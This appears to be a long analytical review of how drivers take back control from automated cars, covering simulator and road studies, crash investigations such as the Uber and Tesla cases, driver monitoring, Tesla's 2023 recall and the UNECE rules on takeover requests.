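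In a small experiment, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise the situations in which their automation would predictably fail. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those failures than in ones they could not have foreseen. Victor's drivers had also heard that objects in the lane were a problem, but many of them still waited for the car to act. According to predictive processing, predictions develop with experience. This may explain why they waited, since they had heard about the car's limits once and had then watched it drive well for half an hour.

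## Do the laboratory findings hold on public roads?

Most patterns from the laboratory also appear on public roads, but the times differ. Drivers in real traffic seem to take over somewhat sooner than drivers in simulators, and they drive about as well as usual afterwards if the request to take over comes early. Their gaze still takes about 15 seconds to return to normal. The evidence is weakest for emergencies, because researchers can't stage near-collisions in public traffic. Crash investigations provide some evidence, but they also have limitations.

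### What an experiment leaves out

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. Average takeover times hardly varied with the realism of the equipment, at 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators, 2.84 in the middle group and 2.57 in the most realistic group. This is only mildly reassuring because the most realistic group combined the five real-car studies with 40 that used moving simulators, so we can't tell from these averages how real cars compare.

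Participants in a simulator can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry. But they know they are in an experiment, so they probably expect something to happen. Drivers take over faster when they expect a request or have already practised responding to one, and an owner whose car has driven itself for months without trouble has neither advantage.

*Highly automated driving* reports an experiment in which 113 people each faced a single critical takeover. This is closer to real life than the usual design, in which each person faces several, although all the participants had just completed a training phase.

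### The same request in a simulator and on a motorway

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, directly compared drivers on public roads with drivers in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, on two English motorways. Another 26 drove a simulator that didn't move. Both groups heard and saw a request to resume control, and later a message that automation was available again. There was no hazard, and the researchers asked drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

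| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The median response time was about 1.5 seconds shorter on the motorway. At 70 mph (113 km/h), the limit on both roads, a car covers 46 metres in that time. But it would have covered 482 metres during the slowest motorway response.

The real road may not explain the whole difference. Drivers in the simulator had to find and press a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, while those in the Tesla could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The motorway drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance purposes, had used driver assistance before, and had been told to monitor whether Autopilot was on. Eriksson and colleagues think these differences mattered less than the driving environment, because earlier comparisons of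 other in-car tasks had found gaps of a similar size. But the touchscreen could easily have mattered more than they think, since drivers have to look at it to use it. Letting the simulator drivers switch off the automation with the brake would show whether it did.

Both groups also had far more practice than an ordinary driver. The car asked for a change of control every 30 to 45 seconds, so each motorway driver took over about 12 times in 20 minutes. The 3.08-second figure therefore comes from alert people who knew that another request was coming.

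A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same measurements as driving on the road, and relative validity if an effect goes in the same direction in both settings. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that their simulator lacks absolute validity but has relative validity, because takeover times in the simulator and on the road had a correlation of 0.97.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted the times in each setting from shortest to longest before correlating them. Two sorted lists both rise, so they will correlate strongly even if the drivers have nothing in common. The result shows that the two sets of times have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that whatever slows a driver in the simulator also slows her on the road. To test that, researchers need to vary a factor such as what the driver is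 doing when the request comes.

### Takeovers in real traffic

Naujoks and others studied takeovers on motorways around Stuttgart (*Noncritical State Transitions During Conditionally Automated Driving on German Freeways*, 2019). They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a human driver secretly plays the part of the automation. Thirty-four people did everyday tasks for about 5 or 15 minutes before the car asked them to take over. They took over more slowly if the task had required them to hold something or turn away from the road, and their lane position then varied more for a short while. Most rated the takeovers as harmless.

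This agrees with the simulator finding that holding a device delays a takeover much more than just looking at one. It is good evidence that simulators have relative validity for the effect of holding a device, which is the factor designers can most easily control.

The effect of practice also carries over to public roads. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) observed 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, again with a hidden human driver. The participants resumed control faster as they gained experience, and their driving afterwards was almost indistinguishable from manual driving. However, the system was designed for congested traffic, so these results may not extend to motorway speeds.

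Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, recorded what drivers did after a take-over request. Thirty people each received four requests, after five or six minutes of automated driving in which they could do whatever they liked. They were already looking at the road when 38 per cent of the requests came. In 72 per cent of cases, their first response was to look at the instrument cluster behind the wheel. They then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched off the automation, in an order that varied from person to person.

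All 30 drivers had switched off the automation within 10 seconds of every request. That is encouraging, but 120 requests are too few to rule out an occasional failure. If drivers missed one request in 40, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 120 answered in a row:

(1 − 1/40)^120 ≈ 0.05

The calculation treats the requests as independent, but they came from only 30 people, so the true failure rate could be somewhat higher than one in 40 without the experiment revealing it. A carmaker with 100,000 cars on the road would be alarmed by even one failure in 1,000 requests.

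In her thesis, Pipkorn adds that drivers who were looking at a non-driving task when the request came were generally slower at every step. About 5 per cent switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead.

The same drives provide the best road evidence on how attention recovers. After the request, drivers took 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did in manual driving. In the Iowa simulator, gaze often took 20 seconds or more to return to normal, so recovery is slow both on the road and in simulators. Part of the delay on the road may be due to the request's position in the instrument cluster, which drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers might recover faster if the request appeared near their line of sight.

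### Why drivers on a test track coped better

Simulator studies often find that people drive worse just after taking over from automation than when driving manually throughout. Pipkorn's test-track experiments found much smaller effects. Seventeen drivers followed another car that changed lanes and revealed a roadworks zone, once while driving manually and twice after automated driving. None of them hit a cone, and they drove about equally well each time.

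The results may differ because of when the warning sounds, rather than because of the test track. In the BMW experiment, and many like it, the warning sounds at the moment the hazard appears. A manual driver can respond at once, while a driver returning from automation must first put down the tablet and take the wheel. She has less time left for the manoeuvre, so she brakes or swerves harder. Pipkorn points out that this could happen even if automation had not affected her understanding of the road. On the test track, the request to take over came five or six seconds before the other car moved aside, so drivers were ready by the time they saw the roadworks.

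The experiment in which drivers were asked to take over 18 or 9 seconds before reaching an obstacle supports this explanation. Drivers given 18 seconds started braking earlier than drivers using adaptive cruise control, and those given 9 seconds responded slightly later than the cruise control group. With enough notice, a driver taking back control may respond sooner than one who has been steering all along, because the request makes her cautious.

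Nobody has yet separated the effect of the warning's timing from that of the setting. Researchers could test this by giving the same early and late warnings on a track and in a simulator. Until then, the track results are a reason to doubt the size of the after-effects reported from simulators, but only for hazards that a car can detect well in advance.

### Why test drivers are so fast

The largest collection of takeover times from public roads comes from companies testing automated cars. California requires them to report disengagements, in which the automation stops driving and a human takes over. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), companies also had to state how long the driver took to respond in early versions of the annual report. The study analyses the times reported from 2015 to 2017.

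Favarò and others examined 1,143 such takeovers from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues report that the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That average must be weighted toward manufacturers with more takeovers, because a simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds. It therefore mostly reflects the companies with the fastest drivers. Eriksson and colleagues note that Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events.

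Liang and colleagues cite the gap between the test drivers' 1.14 seconds and the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis as a sign that real cars and simulators can give very different results, but the drivers also differed. Test drivers are paid to watch the road, know that the software is unfinished, and get frequent practice at taking over. Most of the groups in the meta-analysis were doing a non-driving task when they had to take over.

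The lack of a task can't explain the whole gap, because groups without a task in the meta-analysis still averaged 2.46 seconds. Practice and the expectation of failure probably account for much of the rest. Customers have little of either, so a carmaker that set its time budget from test-fleet records could give them too little time.

### What owners do after the first few weeks

Most experiments end before the driver has had time to get used to the car. *Do you trust me?* suggests that trust can build quickly. After a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car steered around a suddenly revealed hazard. The study used this inaction, rather than a questionnaire, as its measure of trust. But some drivers may have had no time to act, and others may have seen that the car was already avoiding the hazard.

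Naturalistic studies follow people over longer periods as they drive where and when they like. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent each of 20 volunteers in Massachusetts a car for a month. Ten drove a Volvo with partial automation, and ten drove a Range Rover with only adaptive cruise control. Drivers using the Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. These signs included using a phone and taking both hands off the wheel.

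The Volvo group had only ten people, so a few drivers could have produced much of that increase. The direction of the change fits Parasuraman's experiments on complacency, but on the road the change seems to continue for weeks, which no simulator session could detect. A driver with her hands off the wheel may still be watching the traffic, so signs of disengagement don't always mean she has lost awareness.

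In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed where Tesla owners looked on 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards. Some of this difference may come from the traffic, because people tend to take over when something needs their attention, such as a junction. A better comparison would match stretches of the same road, at the same speed and in similar traffic, with Autopilot on and off.

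### Crashes in which nobody took over

In 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The test driver failed to take over in time, even though her job was to watch the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected the woman crossing 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

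The test driver was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Reacting as quickly as Google's drivers, who averaged 0.84 seconds, would not have helped her, because she first had to notice the danger.

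Five days later, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and struck a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel during the last six seconds. A game was active on his phone, which the NTSB thought had probably distracted him. He did not brake or steer away. Tesla said he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds.

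In 2024, two Fords hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a form of partial automation that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The Volvo test-track experiments also put a stopped vehicle in the car's path.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), looked for such patterns in a much larger set of Tesla crashes. When it closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and grouped 467 of them into three types:

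- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver's own input may have switched off the automated steering by accident.

The regulator identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least 10. Most of the drivers for whom the regulator had data braked or steered less than a second before impact, or not at all. In the Volvo experiments, the obstacle was in clear view for only the last 3 seconds. Drivers on public roads evidently also fail to act when they have more time. The third type of crash fits the reports of drivers switching off Autopilot by mistake while nudging the wheel.

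Crash records usually can't show why a driver did nothing. On the test track, cameras showed that nearly all the drivers were watching the obstacle, and most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. On a public road, the record of a crash in which the driver didn't brake would look the same whether the driver was waiting for the car to act, reading a message or asleep.

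### The investigations opened or extended in 2026

Two federal investigations in 2026 concern similar crashes. The Associated Press reported that in the spring NHTSA upgraded one of them, a 2024 investigation of Tesla's self-driving feature, to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The investigation, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, began after crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility.

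Fog makes a silent failure harder to recover from because even a driver who is watching has less time to react. If she can see 60 metres ahead at 110 km/h, she will reach a stopped car two seconds after it appears. That is too little time to wait even one second to see whether her own car will brake.

Since 2025, NHTSA has also been investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. The agency has opened 46 special crash investigations into Tesla's driver assistance in a decade, including one into the Katy crash, in which the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor. More than a dozen of the 46 crashes killed at least one person.

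The second new case involves comma.ai, which sells a device that runs software called openpilot and adds partial automation to existing cars. TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reported on 29 September 2026 that NHTSA had opened an investigation after five crashes. Three people had reportedly died in two of them. In some of the five crashes, the car had reportedly struck a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. More than 30,000 vehicles have the device. An open investigation doesn't establish that the product was defective or that it was controlling the car when each crash happened.

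### What crash files cannot show

Crash files contain only the drives that ended badly. Suppose investigators study 40 crashes during partial automation and find that the driver was looking away in 24 of them, or 60 per cent. Whether looking away is dangerous depends on how often drivers look away when nothing happens. If they do so for 20 per cent of the time, the risk of a crash while looking away is six times as high:

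(24 / 0.20) / (16 / 0.80) = 120 / 20 = 6

If drivers look away for 60 per cent of the time, the same 40 crashes give a ratio of 1, and looking away makes no apparent difference. The true ratio is surely above 1, but researchers can't calculate it from crash files alone. They can calculate it from naturalistic studies, which also record the uneventful kilometres.

Comparing crash rates with automation on and off raises a similar problem. Eriksson and colleagues quote Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as claiming in 2016 that an accident was 50 per cent less likely with Autopilot on. He counted accidents in which an airbag went off. But drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads. In this invented example, automation has no effect on safety at all:

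| | Automation on | Automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance on motorways | 90% | 40% |
| Crashes per million km on motorways | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million km on other roads | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes per million km overall | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The overall rate is 45 per cent lower with automation on, but only because of where people use it. A fair comparison would also have to allow for weather, the age of the car, and drivers who switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult.

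Fatal crashes are so rare that even good exposure data take a long time to gather. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is:

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

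That is about 440 million kilometres. A fleet that had some deaths along the way would need to go further.

Insurers can partly get around the problem because they know which cars have a feature and how many claims their owners make. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute, two American bodies funded by insurers, published studies of BMW and Nissan models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

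Insurers usually know whether a car has partial automation, but not whether it was on at the time of a crash, so any effect is diluted in their data. If a fifth of a car's crashes would normally happen in the conditions where its owner uses the system, and the system prevents a quarter of those, total crashes fall by only 5 per cent. That would be hard to distinguish from differences between the people who buy the feature and those who don't. If the system doubled the crashes in those conditions, the total would rise by 20 per cent, which insurers would be much more likely to notice. Their results are therefore better evidence against a large increase in crashes than against a small benefit.

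## Which safeguards help, and do the rules allow enough time?

Safeguards can get drivers to look at the road and take the wheel sooner, or help them know more about the traffic when they take over. There is much stronger evidence that safeguards speed up reactions than that they improve awareness, and regulations also focus mostly on drivers' eyes and hands. In conditional automation, the most important safeguard may be the car's duty to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

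### What a driver monitoring system can detect

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from what sensors can measure. Many cars use a sensor that detects the small forces a hand puts on the steering wheel. It can miss a hand that rests lightly, and a weight hung on the rim can register as a hand. A camera aimed at the driver gives better information. It estimates where her eyes point, or where her head points if her eyes aren't visible, and software checks whether she is looking somewhere relevant to driving.

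UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets international requirements for partial automation. (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules also apply in Japan and other countries outside Europe.) The car must monitor both the driver's hands and her eyes. If she looks away and doesn't look back, the original version of the regulation sets these deadlines:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
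|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked her to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Told her to take control without assistance | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 550 m |

A look back at the road has to last at least 0.2 seconds to count, and longer if the situation demands it. A driver who repeatedly looked away for just under 5 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would be watching the road about 4 per cent of the time. That share is closer to that of the high-risk drivers in the Daimler simulator than to that of the low-risk ones. The regulation requires carmakers to have a strategy for such repeated glances but leaves the details to them, so the safeguard's effect depends a lot on how strict each maker is.

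A camera can't detect whether a driver is thinking about what she sees, and UNECE accepts in the regulation's introduction that monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A system that checked only the last two seconds of camera footage would have classed nearly all of Volvo's test-track drivers as attentive, including those who hit the obstacle. Adding up their glances over the whole drive might have worked better.

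### Tesla's 2023 recall

The largest field test of stricter monitoring began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled all its cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million. Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it concluded that Autopilot's warnings and controls were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

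NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five changes in the recall:

- The attention message became larger and moved higher up the centre screen on two models.
- Attention checks became stricter near traffic lights and similar controls off the motorway.
- The car monitored the driver more closely just after she switched Autopilot on.
- A driver lost Autopilot for a week after it had shut her out three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
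- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. On this setting, turning the wheel by accident cancels the cruise control along with the steering, so the car slows noticeably.

The last change is the only one aimed at mode awareness. Without it, a driver who nudges the wheel too hard can switch off the steering while the cruise control keeps the car at speed. The change makes the car slow suddenly instead, which is a much better clue that the steering is off than a small change on a screen. But on cars already on the road, owners had to turn the setting on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

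In April 2024 NHTSA began a review of whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Here they are beside the 467 crashes that the agency had sorted into the same three types in its earlier investigation:

| Crash type | Earlier investigation | After the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Struck something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left a road with poor grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
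| Driver overrode the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crash types is almost identical. This could mean that the recall achieved nothing or that it reduced all three types equally, and 20 crashes are too few to reveal a moderate shift. To find out whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with Autopilot in use. It asked Tesla for weekly figures, separately for cars with and without the new software.

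That comparison will be difficult. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 98.8 per cent of the cars by the end of 2025, leaving hardly any others for comparison. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and some high-speed collisions, so a fall in crashes might have nothing to do with driver monitoring.

In a more direct test, NHTSA's laboratory covered the cabin camera, compared the timing of the first warnings before and after the update, and found no difference. The result applies only to cars whose camera can't see the driver, but a driver who wants to avoid the warnings has a reason to cover it. This evidence from the recall does not show that stricter alerts prevent crashes, let alone improve awareness.

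### Giving the driver information before she needs it

An attention warning prompts the driver to look up, but she still has to work out what is happening. Some systems are designed to give her part of that information while the car is driving itself.

One safeguard is a continuous display of the car's uncertainty, which Tove Helldin and others tested in 2013 with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when they needed to than drivers who didn't, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display seems to have helped them judge when to pay attention, but a faster takeover doesn't show that they knew more about the traffic. This kind of display also can't warn drivers of an obstacle the car has failed to detect, because it may show low uncertainty when the car is wrong.

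Vibration can reach a driver who is looking at a tablet. *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis from Rice University (Pandey, 2021), tested awareness directly. The 134 students in the analysis played a smartphone game in front of a recorded automated drive. Half wore an armband that vibrated in one of five patterns to signal an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal or a closed road ahead. Students who felt the vibrations correctly identified an average of 4.33 of the five situations, compared with 3.25 for those who did not. They also looked up less often, and both groups did about equally well at the game.

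The students had spent ten minutes learning the patterns and had then taken a recognition test. In the experiment, the screen went blank 20 seconds before each event, so the students with armbands had to rely largely on the patterns they had learned. Nobody took over, so it is unclear whether glancing less helped or hurt. A driver who relies on the armband and looks up less could know more about the road ahead, such as whether there is an accident, but less about the cars alongside her. The students did worst on roadworks, probably because that pattern felt too much like the one for an animal.

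A vibrating seat might help the driver with the novel more. Pandey describes an experiment by Telpaz and others in which the seat signalled where vehicles were approaching from behind. Drivers who had to change lanes immediately after taking over reacted faster and more efficiently, and scanned their mirrors more systematically. This is better evidence about takeovers than the armband result because the experiment included the lane change. A driver who could feel the van approaching would have a reason to check the right mirror first.

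### Matching the warning to the driver

A single warning may not suit every driver and road. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) report two simulator studies on town and country roads. One, with 37 people, varied the time budget (4, 8 or 12 seconds). The other, with 29 people, compared a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the wheel. Based on the results, they propose, for example, a longer budget and a warning in the line of sight for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and a shorter budget and a warning on the tablet for hazardous events in simple surroundings.

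The studies compared fixed settings, so the adaptive system remains a proposal. Researchers would have to show that it works better than the best fixed setting. The shorter time budget for hazards also needs a better test, because the simulator measured how soon people pressed a button for manual control. Urgency makes people press sooner, but they may know less about the traffic when they do.

An adaptive car would also have to estimate how ready its driver is. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tried to relate readiness to signals from the body. Thirty-eight drivers each took over six times in a simulator, either because a pedestrian stepped into the road or because there was a crashed vehicle in the left lane. Before each takeover they did nothing, held a conversation, or did a spoken memory task. The researchers recorded heart rhythm, skin conductance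 and blood flow in the front of the brain.

The type of hazard affected the takeovers most. Drivers took longer to deal with the pedestrian, and their manoeuvres varied more. The tasks affected driving less, and the bodily signals varied less consistently with them. A car that estimated readiness from the driver's bodily signals alone would therefore miss the most important factor, the type of hazard, which its sensors may be able to detect.

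But the experiment may exaggerate how much more the hazard matters than the driver's state. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free, whereas holding a device delays takeovers most. The researchers also timed the manoeuvre from the first input until the hazard was cleared, and a pedestrian who keeps moving before stopping in the road is bound to take longer to deal with than a stationary car. Finally, the simulator recorded the driver's inputs only once per second, which could easily hide a delay as small as the one Zhang and colleagues found for hands-free tasks.

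### Training, and keeping the driver steering

Training helped DeGuzman's drivers respond sooner but did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track. New owners might gain more from practising a few takeovers, though nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to supply free information about the system's limits, but UNECE acknowledges there is no guarantee that drivers will read or understand it.

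Another option is to avoid the handover by never taking the steering away from the driver. In shared control, the car guides the wheel with gentle forces while the driver keeps steering. Pandey reports the results of an experiment by Mulder and Abbink, in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before they would reach an obstacle:

| Who was steering | Share who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 21.2% |
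| Shared control, working | 15.2% |
| Shared control, malfunctioning | 64.7% |
| Full automation, malfunctioning | 100% |

These figures allow a rough calculation of how reliable shared control has to be. If it malfunctions in a fraction f of such events, it causes as many collisions as manual driving when

15.2(1 − f) + 64.7f = 21.2

f = 6.0 / 49.5 ≈ 0.12

So shared control would do better if it failed in fewer than 12 per cent of these emergencies. This calculation covers only one very urgent situation and assumes that drivers handle a malfunction equally well however rare it is, which Parasuraman's experiments give reason to doubt. Even when it failed, shared control had a clear advantage over full automation, because about a third of the drivers who were still steering avoided the obstacle. The experiment measured collisions and not awareness, so it can't show whether these drivers understood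 the road better or just already had their hands on the wheel. Shared control also removes the main attraction of conditional automation, because drivers who have to keep steering can't read or do other things.

### What must happen after a takeover request

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers conditional automation on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original limited the system to 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. (The Council of the EU listed changes to both Regulation 157 and Regulation 171 for a possible vote in June 2026.)

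The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". From the moment the car issues one, it must do the following:

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or vibration, and shut off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else |
| By 4 s | Strengthen the warning and include vibration |
| Until the driver takes over or the stop begins | Keep driving, slowing down if necessary |
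| 10 s or later | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |
| During the manoeuvre | Brake to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach |

If the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it may head for the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until the driver restarts the car. In a severe failure the manoeuvre may begin immediately, so the driver may not get the ten seconds. The requirement to shut off the car's screen wouldn't affect the driver reading a novel on her own tablet.

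How early the request must come depends on what causes it. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must be able to wait out the ten seconds and still stop before it gets there. If its speed is v and it brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it needs is

D = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the regulation requires the car to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The next table compares the distance for a planned event with the shortest forward sensor range the regulation permits. The times assume the car doesn't slow down.

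| Speed | Notice before a planned event | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m (12.1 s) | 46 m (2.8 s) |
| 110 km/h | 422 m (13.8 s) | 110 m (3.6 s) |
| 130 km/h | 524 m (14.5 s) | 150 m (4.2 s) |

A car travelling at 130 km/h with the minimum detection range will reach a stationary obstacle about 4 seconds after detecting it, so the driver cannot have ten seconds to respond. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and to brake as hard as necessary if one is imminent.

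### Are ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to get their hands back on the wheel and act, and it is in the middle of the time budgets recommended in the experiments Liang and colleagues list. It leaves little or no spare time for regaining situation awareness, since drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot latent hazards reliably and viewers of traffic clips needed about 12 to work out where the cars around them were.

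Because of the fallback stop, the ten seconds differ from a time budget in an experiment. A driver who did nothing in the BMW simulator would have crashed, whereas under Regulation 157 her car should start slowing down if she does nothing for ten seconds. If she were travelling at 110 km/h and the roadworks closed her lane 306 metres ahead, the car could start braking at 4 m/s² about 6 seconds after the chime and stop at the cones about 14 seconds after it, so she would not have to find a gap in front of the van.

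Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, because drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. But a driver who never responds is much safer if the car stops than if it doesn't.

A driver who responds too quickly gets less protection. After a request, the car may hand over control as soon as she takes hold of the wheel and its sensors confirm that she is attentive. To count as attentive, she only has to be looking mainly at the road ahead or at a rear-view mirror, or have her head turned towards the driving task. In the invented timeline, the driver with the novel looks up and takes the wheel within 1.8 seconds. The car could hand over control then, with more than 8 of the 10 seconds left and before she has seen the van. The regulation doesn't let the car switch to partial automation, although some steering support may fade out gradually. This rule prevents one kind of mode confusion,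 but it also leaves her driving by herself straight away.

The ten seconds therefore guarantee time to respond, even for a slow driver, but not time to understand the traffic. A carmaker could keep the automation running until the driver had both taken the wheel and checked her mirrors. Researchers could test whether this leads to fewer collisions than an immediate handover.

The checks before a takeover request are also modest. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns her and issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warnings. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could sleep for up to 45 seconds before the request, and for at least ten more before the car began to stop. A driver absorbed in a novel passes the check easily, as she should,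 because the system is designed to let her read.

### Partial automation without hands

Regulation 171 also requires the car to stop, but only after the driver has ignored warnings to pay attention. A driver who watches the road and waits for the car to brake, as many did on Volvo's test track, would not trigger this stop. The regulation also does not require the car to detect every limit of its abilities.

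UNECE has nevertheless allowed partial automation to do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a first set of amendments that lets cars begin manoeuvres themselves and omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first maker in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed a second set of amendments and sent it for a vote in June. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), these amendments would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, though drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel except on motorways.

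ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, objects that drivers pay less attention as systems become more capable, and that a camera can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention to it. Both points have good support. Its objection to hands-off driving is less certain, because Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle about as often with a hand on the wheel as without. There is better reason to worry about manoeuvres that the car starts itself, because a hand on the wheel might help when the car takes a wrong action, such as starting to overtake at the wrong moment.

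Some governments had doubts too. According to the working party's minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but thought the hands-off and self-started manoeuvres might bring partial automation too close to automated driving.

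### Should carmakers skip conditional automation?

Few people have been able to buy conditional automation. Honda introduced it in Japan in 2021 on 100 leased Legend saloons. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. Chinese regulators issued their first permits in December 2025, for one Changan and one BAIC model on limited stretches of road. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026. The company had described a handover much like the one in Regulation 157, in which the driver gets up to ten seconds to take over before the car brakes to a stop, switches on its hazard lights and calls for help.

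In June 2026 a UNECE forum also approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists late changes to the fallback requirements in the new UN Regulation No. 185. The FIA, the international motoring federation, wants the role of the "fallback user" to be clear and argues that responsibility should not pass to users while the system is driving (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

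Those who favor skipping conditional automation argue that handing control at speed to a driver who lacks awareness of the road adds a risk that a more capable car would avoid, and that a car that can always stop safely by itself is already close to not needing a driver. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave up on handovers after employees stopped watching the road during tests in 2013, and aimed for cars that need no driver.

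The argument for keeping conditional automation is that carmakers can offer it sooner on simple roads, because making a car stop is much easier than making it complete every journey. A takeover request also makes it clear who has to act. In Pipkorn's experiments, none of the drivers who got a request hit the obstacle, whereas over a quarter of those supervising partial automation did. A carmaker that drops conditional automation may also replace it with hands-off partial automation, which requires the driver to supervise continuously and may give her no warning when it fails.

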